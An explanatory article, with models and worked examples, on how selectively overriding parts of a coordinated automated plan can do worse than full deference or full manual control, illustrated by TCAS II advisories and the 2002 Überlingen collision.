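# When selective human override of coordinated AI decisions makes outcomes worse

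## What selective override of a coordinated system means

Selective override means that people carry out some of an automated system's chosen actions and replace or block the rest. It carries a particular risk when the system chose those actions to fit together. For example, when two airliners equipped with the TCAS II collision avoidance system come too close, their computers issue coordinated instructions, called resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend. If both crews comply, the aircraft draw apart. If one crew climbs as advised and the other also climbs, perhaps at an air traffic controller's request, the aircraft may stay at nearly the same height. Two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after one crew had followed its advisory and the other had not.

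The FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes in its booklet on TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system, that adequate separation depends on pilots giving the response that the computer's calculations are based on. A climb, for example, is a good move if the other aircraft descends but a bad one if it also climbs. The question is therefore whether a person who accepts only part of a coordinated plan can do worse than by either accepting all of it or working without the system.

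### Basic terms

A coordinated system is an automated system, or a set of them, that chooses several actions so that each suits the others. The survey *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025) describes coordination as several agents communicating and adjusting their actions to reach a common goal. The definition used here is broader because it also includes a single program that plans several actions, and machines that coordinate without exchanging messages. It excludes a program that sorts a thousand medical scans into healthy and suspect, because each decision does not depend on the others, and a doctor who changes one does not make the other 999 better or worse.

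A person overrides a system by replacing or blocking an action that the system chose or advised. A pilot who ignores an advisory overrides it, and so does an office worker who refuses an AI agent's request to send an email. Designers usually treat this power as essential. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that users be able to take full control of an automated system because they are responsible for what it does. This rule establishes who makes the final decision about an action, but not what happens to the other actions that the system chose to go with it.

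Selective override means that people replace or block some of a coordinated system's actions and let the rest go ahead. It lies between full deference, where every action goes ahead as the system chose it, and full manual control, where people decide every action without the system, as crews and controllers did before airliners carried collision avoidance computers. Researchers who study many such decisions at once often use the term "adherence level" for the share of a system's advice that people follow.

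A crew that ignores its own advisory is flying by its own judgment, but the crew of the other aircraft may be acting on an advisory that assumes the first crew will comply. Ignoring an advisory is therefore different from full manual control. The FAA booklet warns that a crew that does not respond to an advisory effectively takes on responsibility for safe separation, although it controls only one of the two aircraft.

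### Three forms of coordination

Machines can coordinate their actions in several ways, and the method affects what happens after an override. The simplest is a central planner, one program that chooses all the actions. If a person rejects one action, the planner can in principle recompute the rest, provided it receives the rejection as input. Otherwise, the rest of the plan goes ahead as if the rejected action were still going to happen.

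According to the FAA, aircraft with TCAS II coordinate by sending each other messages once a second for as long as the advisory lasts. A computer that has selected an upward advisory sends a message that restricts the other aircraft's computer to downward ones. Usually one computer detects the threat slightly earlier and the second takes the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The message conveys the direction the computer selected, but the pilot may then do something else. The other aircraft's computer has to detect that deviation from the changing altitude, and version 7.1 of the software added logic for encounters in which one aircraft moves against its advisory.

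Some AI products now work in a comparable way. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page for its Antigravity coding tool, describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate through a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work.

Machines can also coordinate without a planner or messages, by following a convention. A designer may impose one, like the rule of driving on the right, or the machines may learn one in training. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013, dating from 1996) illustrates the learned kind with a small game. Two agents each move left or right. They score 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise, so left-left and right-right are equally good. Each agent keeps a record of the other's past moves and chooses the best reply to it. If they match in the first round, say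 on the left, each has a record of the other going left, so both go left again, and each repeat reinforces the habit.

Suppose that a person now steps in and sends one agent right. The pair could just as well have settled on right, but the other agent has no way to learn of the change beforehand, so it still goes left and the score drops to 0. Boutilier adds that agents often cannot observe each other's actions, only the results, and must estimate from those what the others probably did. An override may then take several rounds to affect how the other agents behave.

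### Two yardsticks for a bad outcome

"Selective override made things worse" can mean that the outcome was worse than the better of two alternatives, full deference and full manual control, or that it was worse than both. Let D, M and S be the scores under full deference, full manual control and selective override, with higher scores better. The first meaning applies if S is below the larger of D and M, and the second if S is below the smaller. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define the same thresholds for people working with AI in general, and call an outcome worse than both alternatives "negative synergy". The scores in the following table are invented.

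| Case | Full deference (D) | Full manual control (M) | Selective override (S) | Worse than the better alternative? | Worse than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 88 | No | No |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 70 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 70 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 45 | Yes | Yes |

Results like case 2 are common. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI system working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, and people working alone managed 55%. People who saw the AI's predictions reached 69%, well above people alone but still below the AI alone. When the same design was used with bird photographs, the AI reached 73%, people reached 81%, and the two together reached 90%, as in case 1.

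The 2024 analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations scored 0.23 below the better of the two alternatives and 1.14 above the worse one, though in individual experiments they may have done worse than both. About nine in ten of the results came from tasks in which people chose among set options or gave a number. Where these are separate judgments, like those about hotel reviews, one answer does not affect whether the next is correct, so the experiments provide little evidence about plans whose parts depend on each other.

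That difference matters because an outcome can fall below both alternatives in two ways. One is selection loss, in which the person overrides the decisions on which the system was better and keeps those on which it was worse. Suppose the system and the person would each get six of ten unrelated decisions right, with two in common. In the extreme case, the person overrides exactly the four that only the system would get right and accepts the system's answer on the four that only the person would get right, leaving two correct out of ten. Overriding unrelated decisions like these at random would on average give a score between D and M.

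The other route is mismatch loss, which arises when the overridden actions and the retained ones do not fit together, however good each is within its own plan. In the aircraft example, "first up, second down" works and so does "first down, second up", but taking the first aircraft's action from one plan and the second's from the other sends both in the same direction. This can happen even if the person has judged both plans correctly. A score below both alternatives does not by itself prove mismatch, since very poor selection could produce the same score.

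### Why the stronger claim needs three comparisons

The claim under test is the second one, that selective override can be worse than both alternatives. Falling short of only the better alternative is a real loss, but often a tolerable one. In case 2 the person still does better with the system than without it, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this may be what matters where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In case 4, removing either the right to override or the system itself would improve the outcome, even though keeping both looks like a cautious compromise.

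To show this, a study has to measure D, M and S, preferably on the same situations, but most measure only two. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those results, under 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone. Across the full set, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but among the 171 they scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. In a study without the AI-alone condition, case 2 would look like a plain success. A study without manual control cannot distinguish case 2 from case 4, because the override lowered the score from 80 in both. *AutoAnalysis* acknowledges that the 171 results may also be unrepresentative, since researchers who test the AI alone may be studying different tasks from other researchers.

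The difficulty is greater outside the laboratory because a real encounter between two aircraft happens only once, under one arrangement. Any claim that a crew's override was worse than both alternatives therefore depends on estimates of what would have happened under each.

### One person or several

The person who overrides may see the whole plan. For example, a manager might review six steps proposed by a team of software agents and strike out two. The manager could then check whether the other four still make sense, if the interface shows how the steps depend on each other.

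In the aircraft case nobody is in that position. Each crew decides only about its own advisory, and nobody chooses the combination of one crew complying and the other refusing. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses settings like this, where several people each delegate to a machine and the machines then interact. It separates problems of control, where a machine fails to act as its own user would prefer, from problems of cooperation, where the machines fail to work well together. An override is a remedy for a control problem, but it can cause a cooperation problem when only some of the users override. Evidence about a single overseer who misreads a plan therefore does not automatically apply to several overseers who each act sensibly on partial information, or vice versa.

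Handing one decision to a person can disrupt the other coordinated decisions even before the person has made it. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) deals with agents that can pass a decision to their user while teammates wait for the outcome. It proposes combining each transfer of control with possible changes to the joint plan. For instance, an agent might tell the others that a shared activity will start late, which inconveniences them but gives the user time to answer.

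### Relevance to AI oversight

People increasingly supervise groups of AI agents whose actions depend on each other. How these groups are organised makes a large difference. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) report that one model solved 35% of 23 hard mathematics problems as independent agents, 57% as a team of four and 78% under an organisation that worked in phases. But the most common safeguard for agents, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, applies to single actions. Before an action with outside consequences, the agent pauses and asks a person to approve it, and the prompt shows only that next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once chains of actions grow long, and calls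 on whoever runs the layer directing the agents to keep oversight coherent across the whole chain. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), when a person holds back one planned action, the software should trace which other actions depend on it and continue only with the rest. The EU's AI Act provides for human override of high-risk systems, but a right to reject single outputs does not by itself supply that tracing.

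### The available evidence

Researchers can use mathematical models to prove that a mixture of two workable plans can fail, and under what conditions, but not to measure how often those conditions occur. Accident investigations record in detail who followed which instruction and when, but they mostly cover encounters that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Simulations come closest to the full three-way comparison, because a researcher can run the same encounter with all pilots complying, with only some complying, and with no system at all. The results depend on how the simulated pilots behave, which radar records of actual flights can help check.

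Trading incidents show what happens when people or exchanges stop part of an automated market and leave the rest running. They involve real money, but so many traders react at once that the effect of the partial stop is hard to isolate. Field records and laboratory experiments with people are most informative about selection loss, because most of the decisions in them are independent of one another. With AI agents, researchers can repeat all three conditions as often as they like, although a scripted intervention may have to replace a human one. Cases in which people were right to override are evidence against any simple rule of deference. Actions can be perfectly coordinated and still rest on a false premise. TCAS II, for example, relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports.

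## Theory: how a mixture of two workable plans can fail

Simple models show that a mixture of two workable plans can do worse than either plan alone. This can happen only when the value of one action depends on another action.

### Separate decisions and selection loss

Suppose a machine and a person could each do two tasks, and the result of one task does not affect the other. The machine would score 10 on the first task and 4 on the second. The person would score 6 and 9.

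| Task 1 | Task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Machine (10) | Machine (4) | 14 |
| Person (6) | Person (9) | 15 |
| Machine (10) | Person (9) | 19 |
| Person (6) | Machine (4) | 10 |

Someone who overrides the machine only on the second task gets 19, more than the machine or the person would get alone. Someone who overrides it only on the first task gets 10, which is called selection loss because it is worse than both full deference and full manual control.

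The two mixtures add up to 29, and so do full deference and full manual control. The sums match for any pair of separate tasks, since the same four scores go into each sum. If one mixture falls below both alternatives, the opposite mixture must beat both by the same margin, which is 4 points here. A person who suffers selection loss could have done well by overriding the same number of decisions, but different ones.

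Random overriding doesn't produce this loss on average. If a person can't tell which tasks suit the machine and follows it on each with probability θ, their average score will be θD + (1 − θ)M, which lies between the score under full deference (D) and the score under full manual control (M). To do worse than both over many separate decisions, a person has to choose worse than at random, for example because they feel most confident about the tasks they are worst at.

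### Interdependent actions and mismatch loss

When actions depend on each other, the sums no longer have to match. In the aircraft example of mismatch loss, suppose the pair scores 1 if the aircraft move in opposite directions and 0 if they move the same way. The system's plan scores 1, and so does its mirror image, which the crews would have flown without the system. Both mixtures score 0, so moving the override to the other crew would not help, unlike with separate tasks.

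One number measures how much the combination matters. Call the scores of the two mixtures S₁ and S₂, and let I = D + M − S₁ − S₂. For separate tasks I is 0, and for the two aircraft it is 2. If each of two actions comes from the system's plan with probability θ and otherwise from the manual plan, independently of the other, the average score is

θD + (1 − θ)M − θ(1 − θ)I.

The first two terms are the average that separate tasks would give. The last term is the loss from mixing, which is largest when θ is one half. If I is negative, the mixtures are on the whole better than the pure plans, so mixing raises the average.

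If the system's plan is at least as good as the manual one (D ≥ M) and I is larger than D − M, the average falls below both D and M whenever 0 < θ < 1 − (D − M)/I. When the two plans are equally good, any mixture is therefore worse than either plan alone. When the system's plan is only slightly better, adherence must be almost complete before the system improves on the manual plan.

Longer plans are even more fragile. If a plan works only when all its actions come from the same source, then at 90% adherence two actions match 82% of the time, and ten actions match only 35% of the time. This is an extreme case, because most real plans tolerate some mismatches.

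### A model of two aircraft

The example above gave each crew a fixed plan of its own. A more flexible model gives each crew a probability of reversing its advice. The system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew does the opposite with probability p and the second with probability q, independently of each other. The aircraft move the same way if exactly one crew reverses, which has probability

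p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

If both crews reverse, they swap roles and still separate. Under full deference the aircraft never move the same way in this model, so selective override can only match it or do worse. The comparison with manual control is less obvious. Suppose that crews without advice pick a direction at random, so that they move the same way half the time. The difference is

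1/2 − (p + q − 2pq) = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q)/2.

Selective override is worse than random manual choice only if this is negative. That requires one of p and q to be below one half and the other above it, meaning one crew mostly obeys and the other mostly reverses.

| p | q | Share of all advice followed | Aircraft move the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% | 82% |
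| 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 18% |

In the three middle rows, the crews follow the same share of advice overall, but the mismatch rate ranges from 50% to 100%. Average adherence is therefore a poor guide to risk unless one also knows how the overrides are spread between the crews.

A crew that ignores its advice and tosses a coin will reverse the advice half the time, so the two aircraft will move the same way half the time, whatever the other crew does. For q to be well above one half, something has to push the second crew to do the opposite of its advice. A controller who has chosen the mirror-image plan and instructs only that crew would have this effect. One crew would then follow its advice while the other did the opposite, as happened before the Überlingen collision.

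Crews who can see each other, or who have a controller's help, should do better than crews choosing at random. Let m be the rate at which aircraft move the same way under manual control. Selective override is worse than manual control whenever p + q − 2pq exceeds m, and the reversal rate needed for that falls quickly as m falls.

| Same-way rate under manual control (m) | Harmful reversal rate if the other crew always obeys | Harmful reversal rate if both crews reverse equally often |
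|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 50% | none |
| 20% | above 20% | above 11.3% |
| 10% | above 10% | above 5.3% |
| 2% | above 2% | above 1.0% |

The last column comes from solving 2r(1 − r) = m for the common reversal rate r. At very high rates, both crews usually reverse together, and the harm disappears again. When manual control is good, harm can occur even when both crews follow almost every advisory. Two crews that each reverse slightly more than one advisory in a hundred do worse than crews who manage without advice and fail 2% of the time.

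These figures assume that the two crews reverse independently. In general, the same-way rate is p + q − 2b, where b is the probability that both crews reverse. With p and q both at 0.1, the rate is 18% if reversals are independent, 20% if the crews never reverse together, and zero if they always do. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for crews that rarely reverse. The same number of overrides would be much safer if they had a common cause, such as a controller who redirects both aircraft.

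The model counts mismatches, which do not always lead to collisions. Two aircraft that both climb may still pass at a safe distance if they start far enough apart or climb at different speeds.

### Decisions taken in sequence

One person acting alone can also suffer mismatch loss, if earlier choices determine which later choices matter. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) analyses a person who receives an algorithm's advice at each step of a Markov decision process. In this standard model, a person in one of several states chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to another state. A discount factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. At each step the person follows the advice with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise follows the baseline policy, which is what they would have done without the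 algorithm.

The main example has five states. The person starts in State 1, which gives no reward, and moves either to State 2, which gives a one-time reward of 0.1, or to State 3, which gives none. From there the person moves to State 4 or State 5 and stays there permanently. State 4 gives a reward of 1 at every step, and State 5 gives 0. The baseline takes the route 1–3–4. The algorithm recommends 1–2–4, which adds the 0.1 reward from State 2.

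Each policy also specifies a bad move for the state it never visits. The baseline would go from State 2 to State 5, and the algorithm from State 3 to State 5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that State 2 could represent a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the four possible combinations give the following results.

| First step | Second step | Route | Probability | Return |
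|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows advice | Follows advice | 1–2–4 | θ² | 0.55 |
| Follows advice | Overrides | 1–2–5 | θ(1 − θ) | 0.05 |
| Overrides | Follows advice | 1–3–5 | θ(1 − θ) | 0 |
| Overrides | Overrides | 1–3–4 | (1 − θ)² | 0.50 |

The average return at adherence θ is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95). It is 0.50 with no adherence, falls to about 0.27 when the person follows 47.5% of the advice, and rises to 0.55 with full adherence. A person who follows 90% of the advice gets 0.455, less than they would get by following all of it or none of it. The advice beats the baseline only if adherence exceeds 95%. The general formula gives the same threshold, with D − M = 0.05 and I = 0.55 + 0.50 − 0.05 − 0 = 1.

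An adherence level of 95% is hard to achieve. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode about 71% of a tool's recommendations.

The loss arises because the algorithm evaluates State 2 as if it will also control the next move. The detour is worth 0.05 after discounting, but it takes the person to a state where their own habit leads to a permanent loss. More than half of the worst shortfall, though, comes from the algorithm's advice in State 3. Nobody reaches State 3 under full adherence, so a standard calculation does not penalize bad advice there. If the algorithm advised going from State 3 to State 4, the lowest return would be about 0.40 instead of 0.27, and the threshold would drop from 95% to 90%. Advice tested only under full adherence may therefore contain errors that appear only after an override.

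Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount, there is a decision problem in which partly following the advice falls short of the baseline by at least that amount. The proof uses the same five states and moves the discount factor towards 1, so that being stuck in State 5 lowers the return by more and more. At a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, the baseline returns 98.0 and following the algorithm fully returns 98.1, but 90% adherence returns only 80.5, more than 17 below the baseline.

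"As large as one likes" refers to the absolute size of the loss, and the total at stake grows with it. As a share of the baseline return, the loss in this example approaches 2θ(1 − θ), which is 18% at 90% adherence and never more than half. The theorem proves that such problems exist but doesn't show how common they are among real decisions.

A small change to the example reverses the result. If State 5 gives a reward of 2 per step instead of 0, the baseline would do very well from State 2 and the algorithm would do very well from State 3, but neither policy reaches that state on its own. The average return becomes 0.55 + (1 − θ)(θ − 0.05), which peaks at about 0.78 and is higher than the return of either policy alone for any adherence level θ between 5% and 100%. I, as defined above, is now −1.

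Interdependence can therefore make selective override either better or worse than both alternatives. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that, within their model, mixing can't beat both policies if either one is optimal. It can help only if the algorithm's plan is flawed or leaves out something that matters. They add that people with information the algorithm lacks could bring benefits the model doesn't capture, because it treats overrides as unrelated to whether the advice is good.

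### Advice that allows for overrides

If partial adherence is predictable, the algorithm can plan for it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet value each possible recommendation at θ times the value of the recommended action plus (1 − θ) times the value of what the person would do otherwise, rather than assuming the person will follow it. This turns the problem into another Markov decision process with different rewards and transition probabilities, which standard methods solve efficiently.

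We can solve the five-state example by working backwards from the end. With a discount factor of 0.5, arriving in State 4 is worth 2 and arriving in State 5 is worth 0. From State 3 the person will reach State 4 whether they follow good advice or their own habit, so State 3 is worth 1. From State 2 they reach State 4 only if they follow the advice, so State 2 is worth 0.1 + θ, where θ is the adherence level. The algorithm should send them to State 2 only if 0.1 + θ is at least 1, which requires an adherence level of at least 90%. Below that, it should recommend what the person would have done anyway.

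Advice computed this way never leaves the person worse off on average than the baseline, because the algorithm can always recommend the baseline. The return also never falls as adherence rises, whereas unadjusted advice in this example gives a lower return at 40% adherence than at none. The best advice changes in jumps with adherence, and close enough to full adherence it is the advice an ordinary algorithm would give.

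If designers know only a range for the person's adherence level, they can use its lower end, because that is the worst case for the resulting advice. The same advice is optimal even if the person overrides at the most damaging moments, as long as their adherence in each state stays at or above θ.

Designers need to know the baseline, including what people would do in situations they now rarely meet. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to handle a set of plausible baselines instead of a single one. Adherence is also hard to estimate from records, because when the advice matches the person's habit, nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice. Some variants are computationally hard. If the person will follow the advice in only a limited number of states, even closely approximating the worst result can be intractable.

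One numerical test concerns a machine that wears out over time, where the choice at each step is to wait or repair. If the operator's habit is always to wait, the ordinary advice remains the best available when adherence is 88% or higher. At lower adherence, it returns up to 13.3% less than the adjusted advice. If the operator's habit is to repair once the machine has broken down, the largest shortfall is about 4%. A second test concerns drug doses for a patient whose health can decline. The shortfall reaches 6.5% if the habit is always to give a low dose, but is close to zero if the habit is always to give a high one. These shortfalls are measured against the adjusted advice rather than the baseline, so they show how much is lost by ignoring overrides, but don't establish that the outcome was worse than both alternatives.

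Sometimes an algorithm does not need to account for adherence. When patients arrive one after another and treating one does not affect the next, the best recommendation is the same at every adherence level. The benefit of the advice is then proportional to adherence, as with the separate tasks above.

### The theory of the second best

Economists have studied a related problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published *The General Theory of Second Best*. An economic optimum requires several conditions to hold together. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if something prevents one of them from holding, satisfying the others is in general no longer a government's best policy. As Lipsey restated it in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context.

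The mathematics isn't specific to economics. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, reconstructs the model as a set of variables, a function to maximise and a constraint on which combinations are possible. He quotes a note in which Lipsey and Lancaster describe their theory as "concerned with all maximization problems not just with welfare theory". He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's example of someone who likes red wine best but may still choose white over a blend of the two, even though the blend is closer to red.

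An override is such a constraint because it fixes one action at a value the planner didn't choose. The planner selected the remaining actions to suit the original one. The theory therefore gives a reason to recalculate them, even though carrying them out unchanged would keep the result as close as possible to the plan on paper.

The theorem has limits. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, notes that the problem disappears if both the value function and the constraint are separable, which roughly means that one can assess each variable without knowing the others. He also stresses that the result concerns the ratios at which variables trade off, and doesn't imply that every part of the best available option must differ from the ideal. Wiens explains that the model assumes quantities can change by tiny amounts and that these changes affect value only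 slightly. Climbing or descending is a choice between two distinct options, so the theory applies to aircraft only by analogy. It also doesn't compare an unadjusted plan with full manual control, so by itself it can't show that an override is worse than both.

### Correlated equilibrium

The standard test of whether several people have reason to follow the advice they each receive is correlated equilibrium, which the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives a later definition, in which a random device selects a combination of actions and tells each player only their own part. The advice is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from it when the others follow it.

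His example is the game of chicken, in which each of two players can yield or go. If both yield, each scores 6. If only one goes, that player scores 7 and the other 2. If both go, each scores 0. The device picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only the first goes, or only the second goes. A player told to go knows that the other has been told to yield, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by yielding. A player told to yield doesn't know what the other has been told, and gets an average of 4 by obeying and 3.5 by going. So both obey, and each averages 5. Without the device, the equilibrium that treats both players alike gives each about 4.67.

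Under the condition "given that the others obey", a player who disobeys can hurt the others much more than themselves. Suppose the first player ignores the device and always goes, while the second obeys it. The first player's average drops only from 5 to 4.67, but the second player's drops from 5 to 1.33. Their combined average under this selective override is 6, compared with 10 under full deference and 9.33 without the device. The first player still does no worse than they would have without the device.

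A system's advice need not satisfy Aumann's condition. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, discuss a game that Moulin and Vial proposed in 1978. Players in this game gain by committing in advance to follow a device's suggestions, but would want to override some of them. The first player chooses a row and the second a column. Each cell gives the first player's score and then the second's.

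| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Without a device to coordinate them, rational players end up at top-left and score 3 each. A device that picks top-left, middle-centre or bottom-right with equal probability gives them 4 each on average if both follow its suggestions. If each player can override a suggestion after hearing it, a first player told "bottom" can infer that the second was told "right", and expects to score 4 by playing top instead of 2 by complying. A second player told "centre" likewise expects to score 4 by playing left instead of 2 by complying.

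If both players make these overrides and no others, the device's three selections lead to scores of 3 and 3, 1 and 4, and 4 and 1. Each player averages 2.67, which is less than both the 4 they would get from full deference and the 3 they would get with no device. Each overrides only one suggestion in three, for a reason that would be sound if the other obeyed. Neither player misjudges their own action or ends up in an unfamiliar situation.

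The result depends on each player assuming that the others comply. Players who foresaw each other's overrides would abandon the device and return to 3 each. But people may well make that assumption, and often they would be right. In their review of laboratory experiments, Forges and Ray find that a large majority of subjects follow a mediator's recommendations when invited to, though researchers struggle to establish why.

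### When selective override does harm

Mismatch loss occurs only when actions depend on each other in a way that makes mixing plans harmful. Coordinated actions don't always meet this condition. For example, if two aircraft would pass far apart whatever their crews did, one crew could ignore its advisory without consequence. How much overriding the arrangement can tolerate depends on the size of the penalty for mixing relative to the system's advantage over manual control.

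For the mixture to fail, the other parts of the plan must also fail to adjust. Suppose that in the two-aircraft model the system notices a fraction d of mismatches in time and redirects the complying crew, which follows the new advice. The same-way rate falls to (1 − d)(p + q − 2pq). When one crew reverses 10% of its advice and the other 90%, catching half the mismatches lowers the rate from 82% to 41%, which is better than random manual choice. To match crews who would fail only 10% of the time without advice, the system would have to catch about 88% of the mismatches.

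The distribution of overrides also matters. When actions are simultaneous, one-sided overriding is the most dangerous pattern because it produces a mismatch nearly every time. If manual control is already good, however, even rare and evenly spread overrides can make outcomes worse than manual control would. When actions are sequential, the danger comes from switching control back and forth, which can leave the person acting in states they handle badly or the algorithm advising in states its plan does not cover. In the five-state example, a person who decided once, at the start, whether to follow the whole route or none of it would average between 0.50 and 0.55 at any adherence level. The loss would also disappear if the person learned to go from State 2 to State 4 and the algorithm recommended going from State 3 to State 4, even if control still switched at random.

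## Accident investigations: crews who followed different instructions

In the two-aircraft model, the worst results came when one crew obeyed its advisory and the other did the opposite. Crews responded in this way off the coast of Japan in January 2001 and over Überlingen in July 2002. In both encounters, an air traffic controller told one crew to descend shortly before its collision avoidance system advised it to climb. The Überlingen flight records are detailed enough to estimate what would have happened if both crews had obeyed their advisories, or if the controller's instruction had been the only one.

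### How TCAS II produces two matching advisories

TCAS II works without ground equipment. It sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that also identify them to radar. The computer calculates the other aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, finds its bearing with a directional antenna and reads its altitude from the reply, according to the German accident investigation bureau's report on Überlingen (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). It can track aircraft up to 40 nautical miles (74 km) ahead and about 9,000 feet above or below.

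Every second, the computer recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, if their predicted vertical separation is too small, it issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain. The crew hears "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft, but not manoeuvre yet. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that this is because the cockpit display is too imprecise to steer by and the other crew would not be making a matching move.

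When 35 seconds remain, the computer issues a resolution advisory. It normally selects directions that keep the flight paths from crossing, so the higher aircraft climbs. At Überlingen, a height difference of only about 50 feet determined which aircraft was told to descend. The two computers then exchange messages, as described earlier, to make their choices complementary.

The pilot carries out a TCAS II advisory by hand. He or she has to switch off the autopilot, start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If the predicted gap between the aircraft is still too small, the computer can increase the required speed to 2,500 feet per minute or, under certain conditions, reverse the advisories to both aircraft.

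The system receives no information about what a controller has told the crew. In 2002, controllers learned of an advisory only if the crew reported it by radio.

### The last 50 seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, and the same controller in Zurich was handling them. BFU reconstructed the sequence below from flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Times are in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

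| Time | Distance | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | No instruction |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | Advisory to climb, just as the pilot begins to descend | Advisory to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | Controller repeats the instruction | Starting to descend |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | Descending at about 1,900 feet per minute | Advisory to descend faster |
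| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | Descending at about 2,400 feet per minute | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | Advisory to climb faster | Descending at about 2,400 feet per minute |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had been following the Boeing on their TCAS display since about 21:33. The controller's first message lasted almost eight seconds, and before it ended, the instructor in the right-hand seat, whom BFU considered to be in command, ordered the descent. When TCAS advised a climb, a copilot with no assigned duties on this flight pointed this out. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down.

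The pilot at the controls then pulled back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but pushed forward again after the controller repeated the instruction. The controller added that there was traffic to the right at 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was to the left and had already descended to about 35,600 feet. Anyone who believed the message would have had reason to think that climbing would take them towards the other aircraft.

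On the Boeing, the captain was alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot within about two seconds of the advisory and reached the required rate of descent after twelve seconds. The crew reported the manoeuvre 23 seconds after the advisory, as soon as the radio frequency was free. The controller didn't hear the report because he had turned to another screen to deal with a third aircraft. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

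The TCAS II computers never reversed their advisories. A reversal required the higher aircraft to have become the lower one by more than 100 feet. Both aircraft were descending at similar rates, so they stayed almost level with each other and didn't meet that condition. Designers later revised the reversal logic.

### Comparing the collision with the alternatives

The outcome under manual control is fairly easy to estimate because the Tupolev followed the controller's instruction. It was at 34,890 feet when the paths crossed. Without an advisory, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed about 1,100 feet above it. BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS II had not reacted.

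This estimate removes only the advisories. Without TCAS II, the Tupolev's crew would also have had no display showing the Boeing, and BFU assumed that the traffic advisory had led them to expect an avoidance manoeuvre. A less prepared crew might have descended more slowly, but even at 1,000 feet per minute, which BFU treats as a normal rate, the Tupolev would have been roughly 500 feet below the Boeing when their paths crossed.

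The clearest statement about full deference comes from Switzerland, which took part in the investigation, and is in the appendices to the accident report, BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* (2004). According to Switzerland, a simulation showed that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. BFU published this statement without comment, so it isn't one of the bureau's own findings. Switzerland also had an interest in drawing attention to the crews, because BFU had criticised its air navigation company.

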